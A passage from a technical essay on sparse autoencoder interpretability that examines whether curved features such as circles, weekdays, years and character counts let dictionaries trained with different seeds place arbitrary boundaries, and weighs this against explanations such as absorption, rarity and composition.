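Activations in the same direction from the decoder's offset **b** can share a latent, so the smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest loss has one latent for each ray from **b** that contains data. When the sparsity penalty λ is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. Activations within a distance λ of the offset need no latent, because using one would add more to the sparsity penalty than it removed from the reconstruction error.

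Splitting stops once each ray in the data has its own latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four were ever active, one for each arm. Data on a single line need at most two latents.

But the number of rays can be much larger than the number of features. Suppose the data contain only two features, "blue" and "square", whose directions are at right angles, and each varies in strength. An input with twice as much blue as square lies on a different ray from one with equal amounts. The two features therefore produce infinitely many rays, and each new ratio can justify another latent.

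This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an arbitrarily large dictionary would return an idealised set of features. Under an L1 penalty, such a dictionary would be closer to a list of the training examples. Widening the dictionary will not by itself produce a short list of concepts, even if the network has one.

Peng and colleagues' theorem about atomic features, described earlier, seems to contradict Dorrell's result, but the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem requires exact reconstruction of a rich set of inputs with a fixed number of active latents. If feature strengths vary continuously, no finite dictionary can cover every ray, so the atoms remain the efficient choice. Dorrell's limit lets the dictionary grow with a finite training set until every example can have its own latent.

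Real SAEs are far from that limit. The largest GPT-2 dictionary in the stitching experiments had about 3,000 training tokens for every latent. A standard encoder would also have difficulty reaching the limit, because each latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary and often can't isolate a single ray. With TopK there is even less reason to reach it, since a dictionary with one latent per ray scores no better than any other that reconstructs the data perfectly with k active latents. A wider L1 dictionary can still lower its loss by dividing the data into narrower groups of rays. But on a smooth curve, where each point can lie on its own ray, there may be no natural boundaries between groups.

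## How can a curved feature give each dictionary different boundaries?

A circle with data spread evenly around it, like the one that Michaud and colleagues' L1 SAEs tiled, is the simplest feature without natural boundaries. No point on the circle is a better place than any other for one latent's arc to end and the next to begin.

### Every rotation has the same loss

Take one of these trained SAEs and rotate its encoder weights, decoder directions and decoder offset by 10°. The new SAE treats the point at 50° exactly as the old one treated the point at 40°, with the same activations and the same error. If ℓ(θ) is the old SAE's loss at angle θ, including the sparsity penalty, then a rotation by φ gives an average loss of

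$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \ell(\theta - \varphi)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \ell(\theta)\,d\theta$$

So every rotation is equally good, and the training objective can't choose between them.

If one latent reconstructs each arc, the total squared error over a narrow arc grows roughly with the cube of its width, so a wide arc next to a narrow one produces more error than two equal arcs of the same total width. The best solution with n latents therefore divides the circle into n equal arcs. These can start anywhere, so the seed determines where the boundaries fall.

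Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove a general version of this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. If the data have a symmetry and the error measure respects it, applying the symmetry to an encoding leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. They also find that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, can make such encodings drift, so the boundaries may move from the positions set by the starting weights.

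In a real dictionary, the circle competes with other features for latents. Michaud and colleagues model this as choosing how many latents nᵢ to give each feature so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ is the loss on it. A feature that is simply on or off gains nothing from a second latent, but a curve can keep gaining a little from each new one. In one simulation, a single common manifold took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way.

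### A half-tile shift

To see how matching scores respond to different cuts, suppose an idealised case where two dictionaries each cover the circle with eight equal, non-overlapping arcs. Each latent points to the middle of its arc, and its activation is the data point's projection onto that direction. The second dictionary's arcs are shifted from the first's by half an arc, or 22.5°.

Each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary then has a cosine of 0.92, which looks like excellent agreement. But the two latents fire together on only 22.5° out of the 67.5° on which at least one of them fires, so their firing sets overlap by a third. This overlap is the same for any number of latents, while the cosine rises as the arcs get narrower:

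| Latents on the circle | Width of each arc | Nearest cosine after a half-tile shift | Overlap in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.92 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.99 | 1/3 |

A half-tile shift is the worst case. With eight latents and a random shift, the average cosine is 0.97 and the average overlap 0.62.

With four or more latents, every latent passes the usual matching threshold of 0.7, whatever the shift. Requiring the encoders to match as well doesn't rule out these matches, because the encoder weights also point to the middles of the arcs. Yet the matched latents aren't interchangeable. In the eight-latent example, Li's formula for how well one latent can replace another gives an error of 1.08, slightly worse than the error of 1 from deleting the latent without replacing it.

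Dictionaries can divide a flat circle at different arbitrary boundaries without the disagreement showing up in their decoder cosines. Arbitrary boundaries therefore can't explain why so many latents in real dictionaries have no match with a cosine above 0.7, unless the curves are more complicated than a circle or very few latents cover them.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs on a circle

Suppose the second dictionary has sixteen latents on the circle. Each lies within 22.5° of one of the original eight, so its highest cosine is at least 0.92 and the stitching rule classifies it as a reconstruction latent. Adding any of them to the smaller dictionary raises the error, because the existing latents already reconstruct most of each point. The rule correctly counts none of them as novel, since the circle is the same feature as before.

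Swapping latents in groups is less informative here. Each new latent is close enough to at least two old ones to connect to both, so all 24 latents form a single group. When the whole group is swapped, the reconstruction misses 1.3% of the squared length instead of 5.0%, still with one active latent per point. So a larger dictionary can reconstruct the data better without containing any new feature or combination of features.

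Unless the two sets of boundaries happen to line up, eight of the sixteen arcs straddle a boundary between two of the original eight, so the larger dictionary doesn't simply cut each old arc in half. Each of these straddling latents has two parents in the smaller dictionary, like the "blue square" latent, but doesn't combine two properties.

A meta-SAE could also make the circle look like evidence of composition. Four meta-latents at right angles can reconstruct every direction in the plane exactly, with at most two active at a time. If the circle represents the months, for example, the four might point to January, April, July and October. The direction for February is then 0.87 times January plus 0.5 times April. The meta-SAE explains all the variance, but February isn't made of January and April in the sense that Einstein is a scientist and a German. Rotating all four directions by any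 angle would give an equally exact reconstruction.

### What holds a boundary in place?

Real data, such as the days of the week, may not be spread evenly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the days in a circle and concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. If so, Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday.

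*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that activations for the days of the week form seven separate clusters with little between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that give no time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

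When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty doesn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

If the data form seven clusters, one for each day of the week, an SAE with seven latents can put each boundary anywhere in the gap between two days without changing which latent fires on which day, so two seeds should agree. With fewer latents, the boundaries still fall in these gaps, but the clusters don't determine which ones. Three latents could divide the week into groups of two, two and three days, and that pattern can be placed around the circle in seven ways. If the days are equally common and evenly spaced, all seven have the same loss.

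The gaps are also less clear in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 web excerpts that end in a weekday. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Most of the spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the spread to 0.23. An SAE's input still includes the shift, so the SAE would need other latents to account for the context.

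Data whose density varies smoothly around the circle constrain the boundaries much less than clustered data do. Suppose the density is proportional to 1 + ½ cos θ, so the data are three times as dense at one point on the circle as at the opposite point. Rotating eight equal arcs moves some of the common points closer to the edge of their arc and others closer to the middle, and the effects on the average error cancel exactly. An SAE could lower the error by using narrower arcs where the data are denser, but sliding those arcs around the circle should still raise the error very little. The density has to vary on the scale of a single arc to determine where the boundaries fall, as it does with the weekdays.

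### Curves with ends

A curve with two ends has no rotational symmetry. In the earlier example of five latents that each cover twenty years of a century, moving every boundary five years later makes the first block 25 years long and the last one 15. If error grows with the cube of the width, this raises the total error by 7.5%, whereas the same shift on a circle would leave it unchanged. For the century, training therefore favors a first boundary at 1920 over one at 1925, although fairly weakly if the years are a small part of what the dictionary has to represent.

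Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found what may be a real case of this. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count along a curve. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that tile the curve. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows.

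Latents in dictionaries of different sizes had very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues call the tiling "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling.

An anchor alone can't explain why the ranges stay the same as the dictionary grows, because six tiles have different boundaries from five even if both tilings start at zero. The number of tiles along the curve also has to stop growing. The larger dictionaries may have used their extra latents elsewhere, and Gurnee and colleagues did see some splitting by a different property. Three latents fired at about 20 to 45 characters, but one fired for lines of any width, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether the boundaries also stay the same when only the seed changes.

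A distinction that the model uses can also fix a boundary, as the one between letters and digits does in base64. But an SAE is trained only on activations, so the distinction has to appear in them. If a later layer treats 1 January as special but the activations change smoothly around that date, the reconstruction loss doesn't favor a boundary there.

### Curves that bend through many dimensions

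Gurnee and colleagues needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the average activations along the character-count curve, so it isn't a flat arc. Nearby points on the curve have similar directions. As the distance between points grows, their cosine similarity becomes negative and then positive again. The decoder directions of the latents follow the same pattern.

This kind of bending can make tiles look different to a matching rule. Suppose that, as a feature goes once around its cycle, the activation goes once around one circle, twice around a second and three times around a third, all of equal size and at right angles to each other. Keep the eight equal arcs and the half-tile shift from before. The cosine between neighbouring latents falls from 0.92 to

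$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\cos 22.5^\circ + \cos 45^\circ + \cos 67.5^\circ\right) \approx 0.67$$

The latents fire on the same points as before and still overlap by one third, but none has a match above 0.7. With five circles instead of three, the cosine would be 0.33. The percentage of shared latents could therefore be 100 for one curve and zero for another, even though the two dictionaries' boundaries differ by the same amount in both cases.

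This argument has a limit. After a half-tile shift, the middle of one dictionary's arc lies at the edge of the other's, so the cosine between the two latents is also the cosine between a latent's direction and the data at the edge of its own arc. At a cosine of 0.67, the latent reconstructs only 45% of the data's squared length at that edge. An SAE that used one latent per point would therefore benefit a lot from adding more latents, which would raise the cosines again.

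Overlapping latents can avoid this problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, two or three of the ten latents are active at a time, and together they reconstruct all 150 character counts quite closely. Latents that combine in this way can have directions further apart and still reconstruct the curve well. So arbitrary boundaries should produce unmatched latents mainly where a curve bends through many dimensions and several latents reconstruct each point together, or where the dictionary covers the curve poorly.

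### SAE designs cut different shapes

The type of SAE also affects the shape of the region where a latent can fire. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each latent in an L1 or JumpReLU SAE fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the k with the highest activations, so its region is a union of pyramid-like wedges. The researchers conclude that L1 and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle.

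A half-space that cuts a flat circle contains a single arc of it. But *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that although a half-space is convex, the part of the data inside it need not be. On a curve that bends enough, that part can consist of several separate stretches. For example, on a helix that makes one turn every ten years, a flat boundary parallel to the axis would make a latent fire once per decade, like the last-digit latents that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The latent's many boundaries on the curve would all come from one flat cut.

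The shape of these regions may explain an important result from Michaud and colleagues. When they varied the strength of the data, with distances from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, even when more were available.

If a latent with a flat boundary fires within 22.5° of its direction on points at distance 1 from the centre, it fires within 62° on points at distance 2 and never on points closer than 0.92. It therefore can't keep to the same narrow arc as distance changes. Only a flat boundary through the centre covers the same arc at every distance, and that arc is half the circle. Four latents with such boundaries, pointing in opposite pairs, can rebuild every point exactly.

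Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case, and they think this result is probably the best argument that SAEs don't waste large numbers of latents on manifolds. But they tested only L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK latent can cover a wedge that has the same angle at every distance, so the result may not carry over to TopK. Even with just four latents, the objective doesn't determine which way they point if the data are equally dense in every direction, because rotating all four by 45° leaves the loss unchanged.

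In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent fires also depends on how strongly all the others respond, including latents for unrelated features. If a token has many other strong features, a latent near the edge of its range may fall outside the top k. So the boundaries on a curve can move from one token to the next within a single dictionary.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE doesn't have to tile a manifold at all. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it can represent one:

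| | Latents used for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the dimensions it occupies | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | Many | A larger set that changes gradually and overlaps heavily |

In compact capture, the latents work like coordinate axes. Their activations change smoothly along the manifold instead of dividing it into regions. Bhalla and colleagues give a theorem for when this happens. For a manifold that occupies k dimensions, the theorem requires k latents that span exactly those dimensions, good reconstruction, and an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1) between any two directions in the dictionary. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. A dictionary that already tiles the circle with eight latents exceeds this limit, because neighbouring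 directions have a cosine of 0.71. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that can use negative activations. With ordinary non-negative activations, a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents instead of two.

Two dictionaries that capture the same manifold can still differ, because their axes can be as arbitrary as the boundaries between tiles. In four dimensions, for example, you can choose two sets of perpendicular axes so that every axis in one set has an absolute cosine of 0.5 with every axis in the other. Dictionaries that used these two sets would both leave the manifold undivided, but none of their latents would match.

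An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that features in a shared subspace can be hard to reproduce. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features that lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs must have left large gaps in the plane or learned directions that pointed partly out of it. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low probability, because four or more latents spread evenly around the plane would match at 0.7 however they were rotated.

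Bhalla and colleagues tested their three categories on artificial data made from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed six versions of each in a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four of the 48 shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25.

With few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes. With more, a small group of latents captured each shape, and with more still, the representation became diluted. Capture scored best at a k of about 4, which is surprisingly low because each shape occupies one to four dimensions, and capturing four shapes at once would take ten or eleven latents on average. A different measure, based on which latents fire together, separated the shapes most clearly at a k of about 8 to 16, closer to what you would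 expect. The order of the three regimes therefore seems more reliable than the exact k at which capture is best.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. For each manifold, such as years, colours or temperatures, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the chosen latents could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that real SAEs are in the diluted regime.

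*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its study, describes two latents that fire at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. One is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other is for extreme heat. Both labels make sense, but you can't tell from them that the two latents belong to the same curve.

Each SAE's ten strongest latents for the years had smooth, overlapping ranges. Most of the SAEs had both decade and last-digit latents, which divide the same years in different ways. Two dictionaries could cover the years equally well with different mixtures of the two kinds, and so differ in more than where they place the boundaries.

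The researchers sampled points from the space around the seven days of the week, ran them through each SAE and coloured each point by its strongest latent. All the SAEs had latents that favoured particular days, but the regions where each latent was strongest had different shapes. The TopK SAE's regions divided the space by angle, while the L1 SAE's had flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts.

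The map includes many points that the model may never produce. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the space between days is mostly empty, two SAEs can have quite different boundaries there and still assign every real weekday to equivalent latents. The boundaries' shapes should matter more for colours or temperatures, where intermediate values are common.

### Does this explain why seeds disagree?

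Bhalla and colleagues think a curved feature can give each dictionary different boundaries, and their argument covers sets of axes as well as tilings. The circle shows that this is possible in principle. Gerasimov and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to expect dictionaries to depend on the seed.

But Bhalla and colleagues don't test this by retraining the same SAE with different seeds. Their closest experiment compares different types of SAE using optimal transport, which measures how much one set of vectors has to move to become another. Decoder directions agreed only weakly and activations on random text slightly better, but activations on inputs from a single manifold agreed strongly. The researchers conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry of the manifold even when their individual latents differ.

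Some of that agreement is unavoidable because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, two SAEs that both reconstruct a curve well must both preserve the information about where each point lies on it. The comparison also can't show whether the boundaries differ arbitrarily or because each type of SAE produces regions of a different shape. A direct test would be to train one type of SAE with many seeds, find the latents that cover a known curve in each dictionary, and measure whether the boundaries move while the reconstructed curve stays the same.

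## How much of the disagreement do arbitrary boundaries explain?

One dictionary can divide the curve of years at 1920 and another at 1925 without either being wrong. Such arbitrary choices may still not be the main reason why latents have no counterpart in another dictionary. Curved features might use only a small part of each dictionary, or the shifted latents might still pass the matching rule.

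### Do boundaries move in practice?

No published study appears to have compared where dictionaries trained with different seeds place their boundaries on a known curve in a language model. The closest is *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, which compares dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest has one latent for all the days of the week. The largest has ten weekday latents, three that fire on every day and seven that fire on one day each. Single-day latents from dictionaries of different sizes cluster by day.

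Dictionaries divide years less neatly. Only the largest dictionaries have more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents fire on ranges of years or on other patterns, such as the start and end of decades.

This contrast is consistent with the gaps between weekdays fixing the boundaries and nothing fixing them on the curve of years, but it doesn't show that the boundaries on the curve are arbitrary. A larger dictionary can cut a curve into more pieces, so its boundaries would differ from a smaller one's even if each size had a single best position for them. Showing that the boundaries are arbitrary requires comparing dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds.

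The closest comparison of seeds comes from outside language models. The networks in *PhysSAE* take a position and a time and solve a physics equation at that point. Their activations change smoothly with both, so they lie on a surface. *PhysSAE* trained three L1 SAEs on each network, with different seeds and 512 latents each. After one-to-one matching, their decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.265 to 0.270, barely above the 0.255 of two random dictionaries. But each latent had a counterpart in the other dictionaries whose activation across the surface correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86.

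This is the reverse of the shifted circle in the previous section, where latents pointed the same way but fired in different places. The likely reason is that the activations occupy only about three to five effective dimensions out of 128, while about 170 latents are active at a typical point. In the remaining dimensions, the latents' contributions only have to cancel, which they can do in many ways. The mismatch in direction therefore comes mostly from dimensions the network hardly uses, not from where the latents divide the surface.

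The boundaries may also move. If two dictionaries each cover a circle with eight equal arcs and the shift between them is random, the activations of nearest latents correlate at about 0.7 on average. A correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 is therefore compatible with some shifting. Picking the best of 512 candidates also inflates the correlation, and *PhysSAE* gives no chance level for comparison.

### Unstable latents share a region

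The best evidence for the strong claim is that the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupy much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions of one seed's unstable latents and found the r perpendicular directions that capture the most of their squared length. They then measured how much of another seed's unstable latents these r directions capture:

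$$\text{EV}_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}$$

Here X_s contains the unstable decoder directions of seed s, and P_a(r) projects them onto the r directions found in seed a. A value of 1 means that the unstable directions of seed s lie entirely within the subspace found in seed a. Averaged over pairs of the 96 seeds, the subspace found in one seed captured another seed's unstable directions nearly as well as its own.

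Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. For latents that never reappeared, its F1 score was about 0.73, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. The classifier did about as well on dictionaries from other seeds as on the one it was trained on.

An unstable latent is rarely just noise, because when it doesn't reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary usually has other directions in the same region. This is what you would expect if the two dictionaries were dividing the same features differently.

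The subspace result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space captures, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction. The autoencoders with different seeds are also trained on the same activations, so even unrelated latents will tend to align with the directions in which those activations vary most. These effects less easily explain the classifier result, because the classifier separates unstable latents from others in the same dictionary.

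### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built the artificial data from the previous section to show that a shared region can produce unstable latents. In that data, 20 of the 100 features lie in a single plane, and those 20 reappear only about a quarter of the time. Each input is the sum of eight equally strong features, and the TopK SAEs had eight active latents per input.

Having too few latents in the plane could explain a figure as low as 0.25, but rotation within the plane can't. The matching threshold allows an angle of about 46° on either side, so a single latent in a random direction in the plane would match about a quarter of all directions there. The agreement between the two figures may be a coincidence.

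Latents can also lean out of the plane. If two latents each lean out by more than 33°, in unrelated directions, their cosine falls below 0.7 even when their components within the plane coincide. The results in Gerasimov and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation better. The latents for the 20 features have a lower effective rank than those for the other 80, and the subspaces they span are clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance. If the latents were confined to the plane, the subspaces would be identical, because the latents would span the same two dimensions with every seed.

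The inputs also make this plane quite different from a circle. Each input contains eight features drawn from 100, including an average of 1.6 planar features. About a third of inputs contain exactly one planar feature, and about half contain two or more. When several occur together, their sum can land almost anywhere in the plane, at many different distances from the centre.

The different dictionaries are not equally good, which is a problem for the strong claim. A dictionary with the true 100 features would reconstruct every input exactly with eight active latents, if the encoder picked the right ones. Rotating the 20 planar latents would make the dictionary worse, because an input with a single planar feature needs a latent that points exactly along that feature.

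The encoder probably can't pick the right latents. Twenty directions in a plane are 18° apart on average, so a latent tuned to one feature responds about 95% as strongly to the neighbouring feature. Several neighbouring latents can then fill places among the eight and crowd out other features.

A follow-up experiment supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error. These sums should cluster around the true planar features, and replacing the unstable directions with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those features. But when the researchers froze the improved directions and retrained the encoder, explained variance didn't rise. So information about the true features was present, but the SAE couldn't use it.

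The synthetic model therefore shows that crowding in a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, but not that the instability arises because several ways of dividing a feature are equally good.

### Does the shared region contain curves?

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of the region by its effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions divided by the sum of all of them. If the directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the effective rank is m. For samples of equal size, it was 0.65 of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents, or about 500, and 0.59 for those that reappeared at most 1% of the time. For stable latents it was about 0.81, or 620 dimensions.

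A flat circle takes two dimensions, and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about six, so the unstable region is far too large for one curve or even a dozen. The strong claim could still hold if the region contains many curves, since 80 curves like the character count would fill 480 dimensions if they didn't overlap. But we can infer very little about what the region contains from the fact that latents share 500 of 768 dimensions.

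A shared linear subspace need not contain any curves. The synthetic model has no curves, since all of its features are separate directions. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the low rank may reflect known properties of transformers, whose activations tend to concentrate in a narrow range of directions and whose attention layers often write to only a few dimensions. Neither property requires a feature that varies continuously.

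The descriptions of unstable latents are a more serious problem, because they mostly concern the surface form of words. Besides "substring", they often use the word "starting", which appears in 27.6% of the explanations of unstable latents, compared with 5.2% for stable ones. None of the representative explanations that Gerasimov and colleagues publish clearly describes a range of years or temperatures, or any other position on a scale.

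Even if spelling has a geometry and the latent for words starting with "wa", "por" or "po" is one arbitrary piece of it, this would be an arbitrary division of many separate items, which don't have to lie on a curve. If most unstable latents are like this, "arbitrary boundaries" is a roughly accurate description, but curved features are not the cause.

Some curves may also go unnoticed because each automatic explanation describes only one latent. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents covering a manifold may only make sense as a group. This concern would be more convincing if the explanations were vague or wrong, but those counted here predicted when the latent fired with an accuracy above 0.7, although that test was lenient, as described earlier.

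### How many latents would curves need?

Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each and found that about 19,000 latents in each had no counterpart in the other. For tiles to make up half of these, at least 9,500 latents would have to lie on curved features. That would require about 950 curves at ten latents per curve, as in the character-count example. At the same rate, 80 curves would account for half of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in GPT-2.

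Nobody knows how many curved features a language model has. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine that they chose in advance, including age, temperature and political bias. They also searched for groups of latents that tend to fire together, or to exclude one another, after accounting for the influence of all other latents. They recovered several of the known curved features and found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The list of known curved features is therefore incomplete, but one new find doesn't show that there are hundreds.

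A different approach is to ask how many latents a curve would attract. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i to the power −(1 + α), and n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to n to the power −β. Tiles win the competition for latents if β is smaller than α. The number of features that a dictionary of N latents discovers then grows only as

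$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

L1 SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. With that β and an α of 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large would learn only five times as many features and use most of its latents as tiles.

However, the estimate of α is doubtful. Michaud and colleagues estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequency falls with rank among Gemma Scope latents. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. Frequencies would then fall so slowly that the next rare feature would almost always be worth more than another tile. They also derive values between 0.07 and 0.34 from language model scaling laws, but call that approach highly speculative.

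If dictionaries used many latents as fine tiles, many latents would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary of 262,000 latents that they examined more closely, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had once started to tile some manifold there. SAEs on the image model Inception-v1 had more near-identical pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than tiles.

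This evidence rules out less than it seems to. Latents that divide a gently bending curve into fine tiles would match across seeds, so fine tiling could not explain the unmatched latents. The strong claim requires coarse tiles or curves that bend through many dimensions, neither of which would produce near-identical neighbours.

The varying-strength result from the previous section is a bigger obstacle. If real features vary in strength, as Michaud and colleagues think they do, a circle uses only four latents, one for each end of two axes, however large the dictionary is. Filling 9,500 places would then require more than 2,000 circles.

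But the direction of the axes can still be arbitrary. Suppose a feature occupies six dimensions, has no preferred axes, and takes twelve latents in each dictionary. If the two sets of axes are randomly oriented, slightly less than half of the latents have a match at 0.7. In three dimensions about 90% do, and in two dimensions all of them do. Axes are therefore a more likely source of unmatched latents than boundaries, because their directions can differ much more. The data would have to be nearly symmetric in all six dimensions, though, and for most real features it probably isn't.

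### L1 dictionaries and an untrained network

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that L1 latents divide up the years and weekdays much as latents in other designs do. If arbitrary boundaries caused most of the disagreement between SAEs, L1 SAEs should therefore disagree with each other about as much as TopK SAEs do. They don't in GPT-2, where the earlier comparison of designs found almost no unstable latents in the L1 SAEs.

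TopK's looser constraint can explain why TopK dictionaries have so many more unmatched latents than L1 dictionaries. As shown earlier, it lets latents point in different directions without increasing the loss, even when all the data lie on a single straight line. Arbitrary boundaries can't explain the difference. L1 dictionaries may disagree about boundaries without anyone noticing, because shifted tiles on a gently bending curve still pass the threshold of 0.7, but the same is true of tiles in a TopK dictionary.

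It would also help to see both findings in the same dictionary, because Bhalla and colleagues didn't vary the seed and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't look for tiles. *PhysSAE* shows that L1 training doesn't always give reproducible directions.

The untrained GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control hasn't learned that 1943 comes just before 1944, so it has no curve of years for an SAE to divide. Yet its SAE dictionaries disagree far more than those of the trained network, as described earlier. Instability therefore doesn't require learned curves, and most of what training adds to GPT-2 seems to make dictionaries agree.

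A defender can reply that a random network still mixes the vectors of neighbouring tokens in many proportions. Its activations may therefore form a continuous cloud without natural divisions, which every dictionary would have to divide arbitrarily. This is a reasonable account of the untrained network, but it weakens the case for curved features, because any part of the activations without clear structure could then produce unmatched latents.

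### What the other explanations predict

The other candidates are composition, absorption, rare features, incomplete training and local optima. They make different predictions about what an unmatched latent is and what should improve agreement:

| Explanation | What an unmatched latent is | What should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries on curves | One tile of a continuous feature | Gaps in the data, narrower tiles | No seed comparison on a known curve in a language model |
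| Composition | A sum of parts that the other dictionary keeps separate | Letting more latents fire | In TopK SAEs, this usually lowers agreement |
| Hierarchy and absorption | A special case that another dictionary leaves to a general latent | Letting more latents fire, shorter training | Both usually lower agreement |
| Rare features | Something the other dictionary lacks | More examples | Unstable latents fire less often, but still quite often |
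| Incomplete training | A latent that is still moving | Longer training | The unstable share levels off at about 8% |
| Local optima | Part of a worse solution | Better optimisation | Seeds should end at different losses |

Composition explains why a dictionary has a latent for "blue square", but not why two seeds would disagree, since both could learn that latent. It leads to disagreement only if several sets of combinations work about equally well.

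Absorption better explains what unstable latents respond to. Many respond to the first few letters of a word, and a dictionary could learn such narrow latents when it divides up a general latent for a first letter. Which special cases get their own latent can depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe feature learning as dividing activation space into useful categories that can themselves be divided further. On this view, the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but they follow a hierarchy rather than a curve.

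Rarity is the most commonly cited cause of disagreement. Summarising the field's experience, Barez and colleagues say that frequent, clear features are stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Peng and colleagues theorise that a dictionary recovers the most common features first. Near the limit of its capacity, many features are about equally rare, so swapping one for another hardly changes the loss. The choice between them is also arbitrary, but it determines which features are included rather than where the boundaries between features fall.

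However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 don't seem to lack training examples. At their average firing rate, each would fire about 1.8 million times in a billion training tokens. A few very active latents could be raising that average, but the average for stable latents is only about 2.4 times as high.

If rarity explains the instability, a larger dictionary should raise the unstable share, because it adds rarer features. If boundaries explain it, the share should fall, because a larger dictionary divides the same curves into narrower tiles, which match more easily. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell in four of the nine layers they tested and rose in five, so neither explanation fits every layer. In all three models, the share fell in the earliest layer tested and rose in the latest. At layer 4 of GPT-2, for example, it fell from 22% to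 9%.

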